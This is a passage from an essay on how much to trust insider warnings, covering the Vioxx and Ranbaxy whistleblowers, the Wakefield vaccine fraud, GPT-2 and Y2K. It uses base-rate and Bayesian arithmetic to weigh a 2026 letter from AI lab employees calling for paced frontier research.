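David Graham had worked at the FDA for 20 years and was a senior scientist in its Office of Drug Safety, which monitors drugs for problems after they go on sale. VIGOR had worried him because millions of people would take Vioxx and heart attacks are common, so even a small increase in risk could harm tens of thousands. He and colleagues therefore studied the records of 1.39 million patients of the health provider Kaiser Permanente, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*.

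Graham (2004) gave the Senate the results seven weeks after the withdrawal, in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. High doses of Vioxx had raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death to 3.7 times the risk with Celebrex, a rival drug, and low doses had raised it to 1.5 times. He estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra cases in the United States, and that 30 to 40 percent of those people had probably died.

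He got that range by applying the risks in Merck's own two trials to the American public, so accepting it did not require trusting him or his Kaiser study. Sandra Kweder, who testified for the FDA, objected that "these are not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model. The figure did depend on assumptions. Graham's report on the Kaiser study had put the number at nearly 28,000, which he considered extremely conservative. Listeners therefore had good reason to believe that Vioxx had harmed many people, but much less reason to accept 100,000 as the number.

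Kweder also pointed out that Vioxx had a clear benefit. In VIGOR, 16 patients on Vioxx had serious stomach complications, compared with 37 on naproxen. The Vioxx group had 21 fewer of these complications but 16 more heart attacks, and death rates in the two groups were similar. Even when a warning about a drug is correct, people still have to decide who, if anyone, should take it.

### How his superiors responded

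Graham testified that managers had pressed him to change his conclusions before a conference in August 2004, and had threatened to stop him from presenting them. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an email that he change them because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against high doses. Graham told one senator that he softened the wording because he feared that otherwise no one would see the data. On September 22, eight days before Merck withdrew Vioxx, a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor".

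*The Lancet* was about to publish the study when one of Graham's superiors made unfounded allegations of scientific misconduct to the journal's editor, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. The study was published later. Someone who read only the FDA's official statements in the summer of 2004 would not have known that one of its experts disagreed.

Graham sought help from the Government Accountability Project, a group that protects whistleblowers. Its legal director, Tom Devine, then got anonymous phone calls accusing Graham of misconduct and bullying. Devine said he recognized the callers as FDA managers, and they didn't deny it when he used their names. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* reports that Devine tested the claims by putting them to Graham, who could explain his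 research. Devine then asked the callers for documents, which they never produced. He said this "made me believe Dr. Graham far more".

Devine's organization exists to defend people like Graham, so he wasn't neutral. But his method was sound and didn't require him to understand epidemiology. Like the dossier on Jeffrey Wigand, the calls alone were weak evidence. The managers' failure to support the charge when asked was much better evidence.

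Graham had no reported shares in any drug company, but senators still questioned his neutrality. Orrin Hatch asked about a co-author who, he had heard, was a paid consultant to lawyers suing Merck. Graham replied that the man had been a consultant to Pfizer, which sold Celebrex, and that he hadn't known this when he invited him. Hatch's question was fair, because Graham's study had compared Vioxx with Celebrex. The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, raised a rumor that Graham planned to get rich as an expert witness. Graham answered that he could have done so years earlier over other drugs he had helped remove from the market.

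Someone had also suggested that Curt Furberg, an FDA adviser, should stay out of a review of the painkiller Bextra. He was said to have an "intellectual conflict of interest" because he had analyzed the data and concluded that the drug might be dangerous. By that standard, anyone who finds a danger is too biased to discuss it. Bextra later left the market because of its heart risks, as NEJM Clinician notes.

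Graham did have another kind of stake, since his job and reputation depended on finding dangerous drugs. The managers also had one, because the office that approved Vioxx also decided whether to act against it, and agreeing with Graham meant admitting a mistake.

Graham's track record was a better guide than either side's motives. He had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs, and only two were still on sale. That is impressive, but his own research had helped to remove several of them, so the figure partly reflects his influence. At the hearing he named five more drugs that needed a closer look, including Bextra, and anyone could follow what happened to them. The weight-loss drug Meridia left the American market in 2010 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes. The FDA tightened control of the acne drug Accutane, as Graham had urged. The asthma drug Serevent stayed on sale with a strong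 warning, and the cholesterol drug Crestor became one of the most widely prescribed medicines in the country. Graham had asked for further study of Crestor's effect on the kidneys, so its success doesn't prove him wrong, but a listener who assumed that all five drugs would prove as dangerous as Vioxx would have been mistaken.

Graham also complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone could show with 95 percent certainty that it wasn't. He pointed out that people take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the 95 percent standard limits how often a harmless drug would look harmful and doesn't measure how likely a given drug is to be harmful. But he was right that requiring strong proof of harm protects the product, even though requiring strong proof that a drug works protects patients.

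### Dinesh Thakur and the test dates at Ranbaxy

Graham worked for the regulator and had little to gain financially. Dinesh Thakur worked for the company he accused and received about $48.6 million.

Thakur joined Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic medicines, in 2003. According to Katherine Eban's 2013 account in *Fortune*, his boss asked him in 2004 to check the data behind the company's applications to sell drugs around the world. He found that Ranbaxy had invented much of it. He resigned in 2005, after senior managers heard the findings, and wrote to the FDA under a false name. In 2007 he sued for a reward under the False Claims Act.

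FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factories in 2006 and 2008. Companies have to test stored samples of a drug at intervals, such as three, six and nine months, to show that it doesn't break down before its expiry date. The US Department of Justice later said Ranbaxy had run some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, and had given the FDA false dates. An inspector could discover this by comparing laboratory records with the company's submissions, without forming any opinion of Thakur.

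In May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including making false statements to the FDA. The company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties, and Thakur's reward came out of the civil settlement. The plea covered particular drugs from two factories, so it didn't confirm everything he had alleged.

Thakur's reward was thousands of times what CBS had paid Wigand, but he could collect it only if the government recovered money. People paid on other terms can raise false alarms. For example, lawyers preparing to sue vaccine makers paid Andrew Wakefield, whose warning about a childhood vaccine was wrong. The slowness of the Ranbaxy case is more troubling than the reward. The guilty plea came nearly eight years after Thakur first wrote to the FDA, and the agency let both factories keep exporting to the United States for the first three of those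 years.

### Why sponsored studies favor the sponsor

Ranbaxy lied about its data, but companies can get favorable research without anyone lying. In the small 1999 study of cancer drugs that Goldman cites, Mark Friedberg and colleagues reviewed articles on whether new drugs were worth their cost. They found unfavorable conclusions in 1 of 20 articles sponsored by companies (5 percent) and 9 of 24 sponsored by nonprofits (38 percent).

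A larger body of evidence shows a smaller gap. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues, including Lisa Bero, who also studied reviews of passive smoking, updated a review for Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical research. They examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The ratios below show how much more often the company-sponsored studies had each feature.

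| Feature of the study | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Results favorable to the product | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favorable to the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A ratio of 1.34 doesn't tell a reader how far to discount a sponsored study. Suppose that a fair study favors a new drug 70 percent of the time if the drug is better than its rival, and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. If half of new drugs are better, 45 percent of fair studies will favor the new drug. Companies could raise that to 60 percent, which is 1.33 times as many, in either of two ways:

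- Their studies are biased, and favor 50 percent of the drugs that aren't better instead of 20 percent.
- Their studies are fair, but they test only promising drugs, so 80 percent of the drugs are better instead of half.

A favorable study should leave a reader only 58 percent confident in the drug in the first case, but 93 percent confident in the second. The Cochrane review gives some reason to suspect bias. It found that conclusions matched results less well in sponsored studies, and picking better drugs wouldn't cause that. Yet the sponsored studies did at least as well on standard checks of quality, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, so a reader who relied on those checks would have missed the problem.

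Vioxx shows how the bias can arise earlier, when a company designs its studies. Psaty told the senators that Merck's early studies were small and short and left out patients at high risk of heart disease. Even if every number was accurate, this design made it easier to find a benefit to the stomach than harm to the heart. Merck rejected the criticism. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, its spokesman Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly in developing or marketing the drug "simply false".

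Authors can also mislead readers by trusting the sponsor. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes Jeffrey Lisse, the first author of a paper that left out some patients' deaths in another Vioxx trial. Lisse said Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, then sent him a draft to edit. When a reporter asked about one of the deaths, he said, "I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me." Lisse may have believed what he published, but readers couldn't tell from his name and university post whether he had seen all the data.

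### What drug whistleblowers tried first

Some people inside drug companies do object. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they had identified in 17 cases settled between 2001 and 2009. Most of the cases involved illegal marketing or overcharging the government. Twenty-two of the 26 had worked for the company they accused.

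Of those 22 insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally by talking to their superiors, filing a complaint or both. Managers told four that the conduct was legal. They dismissed the concerns of 12 and ordered them to do as they were told. Insiders usually went public as a last resort or by accident. Only six of the 26 had set out to use the law that pays whistleblowers, and others learned of it when they saw a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work.

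All 26 said that money hadn't motivated them. That is weak evidence, since people rarely admit to acting for money, a problem Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge. The internal complaints are more convincing, because complaining internally earned no reward and showed the company who was likely to cause trouble. Five people admitted they feared being blamed when someone discovered the fraud. That fear gave them a personal interest in reporting real fraud but no reason to invent it.

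Eighteen of the 22 insiders said the company had pressured them through threats, bribes, worse assignments or dismissal. At least eight described the financial consequences as devastating, and one lost two houses and a retirement account. Thirteen of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related illness. By the end, only two of the insiders still worked in the drug industry. The cases took almost five years on average, and the typical whistleblower received about $3 million after taxes and legal fees. Most thought the money didn't make up for what they had gone through, although 22 of the 26 still felt they had done something important.

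All of these people had won, so the interviews can't show how often drug whistleblowers are right. They do suggest that it would be useful for a journalist to ask an AI insider whom they told first and what answer they got. An employee who complained internally may have emails that prove it. But someone who fears where the whole industry is heading may have had no particular misconduct to report.

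### What AI lacks

Drug companies run trials partly because the law requires them to. Graham reminded the senators that Congress began requiring safety tests in 1938, after a medicine containing antifreeze killed about 100 children. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children in Europe, Congress required more safety data and evidence that drugs work. American law doesn't require a company to show that an AI model is safe before releasing it. Developers choose most of the tests themselves, so they can focus on areas where they expect good results, as Psaty accused Merck of doing.

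Medicine was slower to require openness. Graham told the senators that he hadn't known about the trial that ended Vioxx until Merck announced the results, and that companies tended to publish only the studies that suited them. A 2007 law requires companies to register most trials in a public database and report the results there, good or bad, so outsiders can notice when a result is missing. AI companies have no such register, so a reader who sees five reassuring tests of a model can't tell how many others the company ran.

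The FDA can also inspect a factory and demand its records, as it did at Ranbaxy. These powers don't guarantee that a regulator will use them well, and in the Vioxx case the FDA had the important numbers for four years. But some of those numbers were public, so cardiologists in Cleveland and a consumer newsletter could reach their own conclusions while the agency was still negotiating over the label. Outside experts test some AI models, but mostly with the companies' permission. A government scientist who doubted an AI company's safety tests today might have no raw results to show outside experts.

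## How often are insider warnings wrong?

Jeffrey Wigand, Harry Markopolos and David Graham are well known because they were right, so we can't learn much from their stories about how often insider warnings are wrong. Suppose 1,000 employees accuse their companies of hiding a danger, and 100 of them are right. If journalists write books about ten of those 100 and ignore everyone else, someone who reads only the books will think such accusations are always true, even though 900 of the 1,000 are false.

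Memory can also make warnings look less reliable than they are. A false alarm that does great damage becomes famous, while people forget a correct warning if someone fixes the problem in time. A fair estimate has to include the forgotten warnings, and some government agencies and companies keep records that come close to doing so.

### Tips, lawsuits and internal reports

In the year to September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips from whistleblowers and granted awards to 48 people, or one award for about every 560 tips, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent roughly 12,000 of the tips. Excluding those tips, there was one award for about every 310. The same two people had sent some 14,000 tips the year before. According to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, tips from everyone else stayed at around 11,000 in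 both 2023 and 2024, so almost all of the apparent surge came from those two people.

Neither ratio shows how many tips are true. Counting every unrewarded tip as a failure would include Markopolos's warnings. The SEC pays only when a tip contains original information and leads to a case with more than $1 million in sanctions, so an accurate tip about a smaller fraud earns nothing. In 2025 one whistleblower substantially helped an investigation but received no money because the SEC hadn't yet collected any. Awards also depend on how the agency applies its rules. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, though whistleblowers probably hadn't suddenly become less truthful.

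The SEC also closed 1,095 matters that year without enforcement action, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Some of those accusations were presumably false. Others may have been true but hard to prove, or investigators may have missed the evidence, as they did with Madoff.

Lawsuits under the False Claims Act give a better estimate because each one ends with the defendant either paying or not paying. A whistleblower sues on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department decides whether to join. Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, studied about 4,000 of these suits from 1986 to 2011. The department joined about a quarter of them. About 90 percent of the suits it joined recovered money, compared with about 10 percent of those it declined. The overall success rate was therefore roughly

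0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30, or 30 percent

*Digging Into FCA Stats Part I* (Mayrell, 2021) found a similar rate in later cases, with defendants paying nothing in nearly three-quarters of the suits that ended between 2009 and mid-2020. But the rate changes over time, and Kramer Levin's *Digging Into FCA Stats Part 2* put it at 76 percent in 2010 and 61 percent in the first half of fiscal 2020.

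Since 1986, suits that the government joined have also produced far more in settlements and judgments than those it declined, $53.1 billion compared with $7.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. In fiscal 2025 the totals were much closer, at $3.05 billion and $2.29 billion. However, Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that about $2.8 billion of that year's health care total came from three verdicts still under appeal, so the government may never receive some of the money.

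Engstrom found that the strength of a whistleblower's case affects whether the government joins the suit, but so do staff shortages and the identity of the company. A suit the government declines therefore isn't necessarily baseless, though critics argue that most are. Joining may also help a suit succeed, because government lawyers can get evidence from other agencies and threaten to bar a company from federal contracts. In a random sample of 460 suits, whistleblowers dropped about 60 percent of the declined ones without further litigation, so no court tested those accusations. In the data behind HSF Kramer's *Digging Into FCA Stats Part 3* (2021), juries heard 28 declined suits, and only four recovered money. That suggests many declined suits are weak, though strong ones often settle before trial. A payment doesn't prove that an accusation was true. Mayrell found that 40 percent of successful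 suits brought in $1 million or less, which a company might pay just to avoid a trial.

Employees' reports to their own companies succeed more often. NAVEX, which sells systems for handling such reports, collected data from 4,052 organizations for its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). At the median organization, investigators found that 44 percent of allegations with enough information to judge were at least partly correct. Across all organizations, investigators confirmed 83 percent of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, 46 percent of those about accounting, and 16 percent of those about retaliation. Employees may often mistake ordinary management decisions for retaliation, but companies also have an interest in clearing themselves of it.

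*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) explained that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems, because they can be a sign that managers want to hear about problems early. Similarly, an AI company whose staff often voice concerns may not be more dangerous than one whose staff are silent.

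Anyone who uses these rates has to avoid counting the warning twice. In the earlier example of a hidden test result, 5 percent was the reader's estimate before anyone spoke, whereas the 30 percent success rate for lawsuits already reflects the fact that someone sued. A reader who starts from 30 percent should adjust it only for whatever makes a particular suit stronger or weaker than usual. If the whistleblower has a kind of document that is three times as common in true cases as in false ones, the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 9 to 7, or 56 percent.

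### Andrew Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and 12 co-authors. They described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The researchers wrote that they had not proved a connection, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving children three separate vaccines instead.

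Wakefield didn't work in the vaccine industry, so he wasn't an insider in the same sense as Wigand. But he had training and access to patients that the public lacked. Parents had to decide whether to trust him, and many did. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04. Measles began spreading again, and in 2006 a 13-year-old boy became the first person in Britain to die of it in 14 years.

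In 2002, a Danish study of more than 537,000 children found that autism was no more common among those who had received the vaccine. In 2004, the journalist Brian Deer reported in the *Sunday Times* that lawyers preparing to sue vaccine makers had been funding Wakefield's research, and that some of the children Wakefield studied were involved in the legal action. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation that year. His own fees eventually came to more than £400,000. He had also applied for a patent on a possible rival to the vaccine.

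In 2010 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly and had put children through invasive tests without proper ethical approval. *The Lancet* retracted the paper, and he lost his license. The next year the *BMJ* published Deer's comparison of the paper with the children's medical records. The paper said all 12 children were developing normally before their symptoms began, but the records showed earlier concerns about five of them. Wakefield has denied committing fraud.

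The table shows how the usual criteria would have worked for a parent in 1998.

| Criterion | What a parent could have found | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A doctor at a well-known teaching hospital, with 12 co-authors | Favored him |
| Review by other experts | Publication in a leading medical journal | Favored him |
| Interests | No mention of the lawyers' money in the paper | Favored him |
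| Cost of speaking | He was defying most of his profession | Favored him |
| Evidence | Twelve children and no comparison group | Counted against him |
| Agreement | Most vaccine specialists thought the vaccine was safe | Counted against him |
| Public conduct | Advice that went beyond the paper's findings | Counted against him |

The small sample was the clearest warning sign. British children usually got the vaccine soon after their first birthday, around the age when parents often begin to notice autism. Suppose 600,000 children a year got it, one in 1,000 would have developed autism anyway, and their parents were equally likely to notice the first signs in any of the next 12 months. The number of families who would notice them within a month of the vaccination, purely by coincidence, is

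600,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 12 = 50 a year

A clinic that attracted worried parents could easily find eight such families. These figures are illustrative, but a parent could do the arithmetic once someone had pointed out the coincidence of timing. Two American vaccine-safety specialists, Robert Chen and Frank DeStefano, criticized the evidence in the same issue of *The Lancet*.

The lawyers' money was a good reason to distrust Wakefield, but parents had no way to learn about it for six years. Someone who admired Wigand for standing up to a powerful industry might also have admired Wakefield, who said he was doing the same and left his hospital job in 2001. The difference was that company documents supported Wigand's claims, while independent studies contradicted Wakefield's.

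### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company released a small version but withheld the full one, saying people might use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. Many headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI had been more tentative, calling its decision an experiment and saying it wasn't sure it was right.

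OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. Two Brown University graduates also published their own copy of the full model in August. In November, OpenAI released the full version and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No wave of propaganda written with GPT-2 followed.

People disagree about whether this was a false alarm because they disagree about what OpenAI was claiming. Critics treat it as a prediction that GPT-2 would do serious harm, and many suspected a publicity stunt. Defenders say that OpenAI claimed only that harm was possible, and that a nine-month delay let it study the risk with little downside. They can also point out that people later used better models for the purposes OpenAI had listed. In 2024, for example, OpenAI reported that groups linked to several governments had used its models in covert propaganda campaigns.

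The warning seems to have been a false alarm about GPT-2 but not about language models in general. OpenAI correctly predicted how people would misuse them, but it was wrong, or at least much too cautious, about when this would happen. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were senior staff at OpenAI at the time, so the episode is a small reason to doubt their sense of timing when they warn about AI today. It has little bearing on whether AI could cause human extinction, which OpenAI did not give as a reason for withholding GPT-2.

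### The year 2000 problem

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. For decades, programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so many computers would have treated 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on January 1, 2000 very little went wrong.

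The quiet New Year is weak evidence about whether the repairs were necessary. Suppose that, with the repairs made, a quiet New Year was 90 percent likely if they were necessary and 99 percent likely if they weren't. Someone who had thought both possibilities equally likely should now see a 52 percent chance that the repairs were unnecessary.

Systems that nobody had repaired properly are much better evidence about the Y2K warnings. In early 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Engineers had also found faults before the deadline by setting computers' clocks forward, so the problem was real. But the Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had made little effort to fix their systems also had few serious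 failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries and businesses relied less on old software and benefited from fixes that international suppliers made for all their customers.

The repairs probably prevented many expensive failures, though some of the money spent on them was probably wasted. If the most frightening forecasts had been right, the least prepared countries should have suffered much more than they did.

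When a predicted harm doesn't happen, the person who warned of it can always say that the warning prevented it, so a listener should ask what people did in response and whether it could have been enough. In the case of the Y2K bug, programmers did repair the computers. OpenAI's defenders can't say that withholding GPT-2 prevented harm after November 2019, because by then anyone could download the full model.

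A successful global effort to slow AI would be harder to assess than the year 2000 repairs, because there would be no fixed date on which to expect a disaster. Researchers could still test in a controlled setting whether a model behaves dangerously, much as engineers set clocks forward to test for the year 2000 bug, but they can't yet reproduce the conditions of a world with superhuman AI.

### Which comparison fits a forecast of AI catastrophe?

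The rates for lawsuits and internal reports are a rough guide to accusations that an AI company has broken the law or hidden a test result. If nothing else is known about such an accusation, an estimate of 30 to 45 percent is reasonable. These rates don't apply to Evan Hubinger's forecast of extinction, which doesn't accuse anyone of a specific act.

One alternative is to compare the forecast with earlier predictions of the end of the world, none of which has come true. That is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but not zero, because nobody could have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction. Many of those predictions were also religious prophecies unrelated to any particular technology.

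Scientists' warnings of global disaster have a more mixed record. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Both were wrong. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. But three famous cases can't provide a base rate, and choosing them raises the same selection problem as choosing Wigand.

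Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried a more systematic approach in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, examining 88 cases that people had called false alarms about health or the environment. They concluded that only four clearly were, which suggests that people call warnings false too readily. The other 84 warnings weren't necessarily right, because Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if it had led to unnecessary regulation, and they left some cases open because the science was still unsettled.

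The choice of comparison can change the answer enormously. Suppose that 40 percent of serious expert warnings about a new technology turn out to be right that it will do great harm. Almost none of those harms would threaten humanity's survival. If one in 100 did, the chance of extinction would be

0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004, or 0.4 percent

Someone who thinks superhuman AI would be unlike any earlier technology might replace one in 100 with one in four. The answer then becomes 10 percent, close to Hubinger's figure, even though the record of past warnings is the same. Nobody can look up whether one in 100 or one in four is right, because that depends on whether AI really is so unusual, which the experts disagree about.

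No single base rate can establish how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a non-expert can try several comparisons and see how much the answers differ. Someone who mentions only failed doomsday prophets, or only scientists who were wrongly ignored, has probably chosen the comparison to suit the conclusion.

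## Does agreement among insiders add evidence?

A listener who can't find a base rate for AI catastrophe might count experts instead. Three colleagues soon backed Jacob Coxon, and more than a thousand AI employees had signed a public letter in July. How much evidence their agreement adds depends on how each person came to hold the belief, and sometimes it adds none.

### Ten followers and two judges

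A guru's followers add nothing to his word, and Goldman thinks the same of people who all repeat one rumor. He also gives an exact condition for when a second opinion does count. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim, and another expert, Y, agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false)

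where P stands for probability. Y can fail this test without being a slavish follower. Someone who adopts 80 percent of X's opinions, and is as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones, adds nothing either.

A second insider's agreement can add evidence if that person investigated separately, as a second eyewitness does. It can also add evidence if they listened to the first insider's reasons, looked for flaws the first had missed, and agreed only after finding none. An AI researcher who first heard about a danger from a colleague may therefore still add evidence, provided the researcher would probably have rejected a bad argument.

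Suppose, as before, that a competent judge has a 60 percent chance of believing in a danger if it is real and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. The table shows how the estimate changes for a listener who starts out giving the danger a 5 percent chance of being real.

| Who believes in the danger | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 6 | 24% |
| One judge and ten followers who always agree | 6 × 1 = 6 | 24% |
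| Two judges who share some sources | 6 × 2 = 12 | 39% |
| Two independent judges | 6 × 6 = 36 | 65% |

(In the third row, the second judge agrees with the first 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 40 percent if it isn't.)

The two judges outweigh the group of eleven because their opinions are conditionally independent, meaning that only the truth or falsity of the claim links them. Goldman therefore denies that the larger side in a dispute automatically deserves more trust. He wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationist scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists rely more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

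### Coady's defense of counting experts

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. He argues that Goldman's proof requires an illegitimate assumption and finds the examples of gurus and rumors unconvincing.

Opinions borrowed from someone else can add evidence when the listener doesn't know how good the original source is, because some people are good at choosing whom to follow. If ten capable engineers all defer to the same colleague, that colleague probably knows the subject.

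Suppose the listener thinks the source is equally likely to be a competent judge or a crank, and that a crank has a 30 percent chance of believing in the danger whether or not it is real. The source's belief then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.45 ÷ 0.20, or 2.25, and raises the listener's estimate from 5 to 11 percent. If the engineers' choice makes the listener 90 percent sure that the source is competent, the ratio becomes 0.57 ÷ 0.12, or 4.75, and the estimate reaches 20 percent.

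So followers can add evidence, but however many there are, they can't raise the estimate above 24 percent, the figure for one judge whom the listener knows to be competent. Goldman's condition also still holds, because people who are good at choosing leaders are more likely to agree with someone who is right.

Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's distinction between complete and partial dependence. A student who copies a classmate's answer to a math problem depends on the classmate completely, so the copied answer adds no evidence. Two specialists who read the same new book depend on it only partly, because each uses their own expertise to judge it.

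Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people see what others have already decided and sensibly give it more weight than their own evidence. Suppose two researchers publicly raise an alarm. A third, whose own results look reassuring, may conclude that the other two probably know better and join them. A fourth then sees three colleagues raising the alarm. Hundreds of people can end up agreeing even though only the first two revealed anything about their own evidence. This can easily happen with a public letter, because later signers can see who has already signed.

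### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that progress would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said society might need to buy time, but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI research.

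akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

thezvi also quoted a slightly later count that compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Those staff numbers probably include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among researchers may be quite different. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their jobs, or never seen the letter.

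The letter doesn't mention extinction. Some signatories explained their reasons in comments, and their views varied widely. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace of AI development was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a careless attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good, and wanted people to plan properly in case they ever tried. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal".

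thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, thinks its drafters described the risks vaguely on purpose so that more people could sign. That was sensible politics, but it means nobody can cite the letter as evidence that 1,300 insiders expect a catastrophe. Most signatories could consistently believe that the chance is 1 percent and that governments should still prepare.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who found it striking that employees of such bitter rivals agreed. Their agreement is hard to explain as one company's marketing. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing, and a government-backed slowdown would also restrain each company's competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*,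 writes that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes every signatory he knows is sincere. He is probably right about their sincerity, but sincere people can still have copied their opinions from one another.

Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed the letter. A listener who took it into account in July therefore shouldn't count them as two new sources in September, although Hubinger's estimate and Coxon's resignation were new information.

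### What the signatories have in common

Nearly half the signatories worked for one company, and even those at different companies had often been colleagues. Coxon had worked at OpenAI, as had Jan Leike, who signed as an Anthropic employee. John Schulman, an OpenAI founder, signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a newer company.

Many insiders may also have grown up with the same ideas. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that today's AI debates grow out of the science fiction of the 1990s. In that decade, the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote about a coming "Singularity", after which superintelligent machines might casually eliminate humanity. If insiders absorbed such ideas before they saw any evidence, their agreement may partly reflect what they read when they were young, though the ideas could still be true.

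John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that listeners could assume experts were independent unless they had reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because the same third parties so often influence everyone in a field.

Even a modest chance of a shared bias limits what a crowd can prove. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI laboratories have a culture in which staff would come to fear catastrophe whatever the facts. The chance of finding them in agreement when there is no danger is then at least 20 percent, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement can't exceed

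1 ÷ 0.20 = 5

and a listener who starts at 5 percent can't go above 21 percent, even if 10,000 people sign. Further signatures from the same laboratories won't help much. The listener needs to find out more about the culture, or to hear from people outside it.

Agreement is more informative about things insiders see for themselves. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on the letter that AI models did more of the work every month. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, had written code by hand a year earlier and now only gave Claude instructions. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wished it were harder. Insiders can notice changes like these without having read Vinge. Their reports are good evidence that AI research is speeding up and that AI does more of it. But this speedup is only one step in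 the argument for a catastrophe, and insiders have no similar experience of the later steps.

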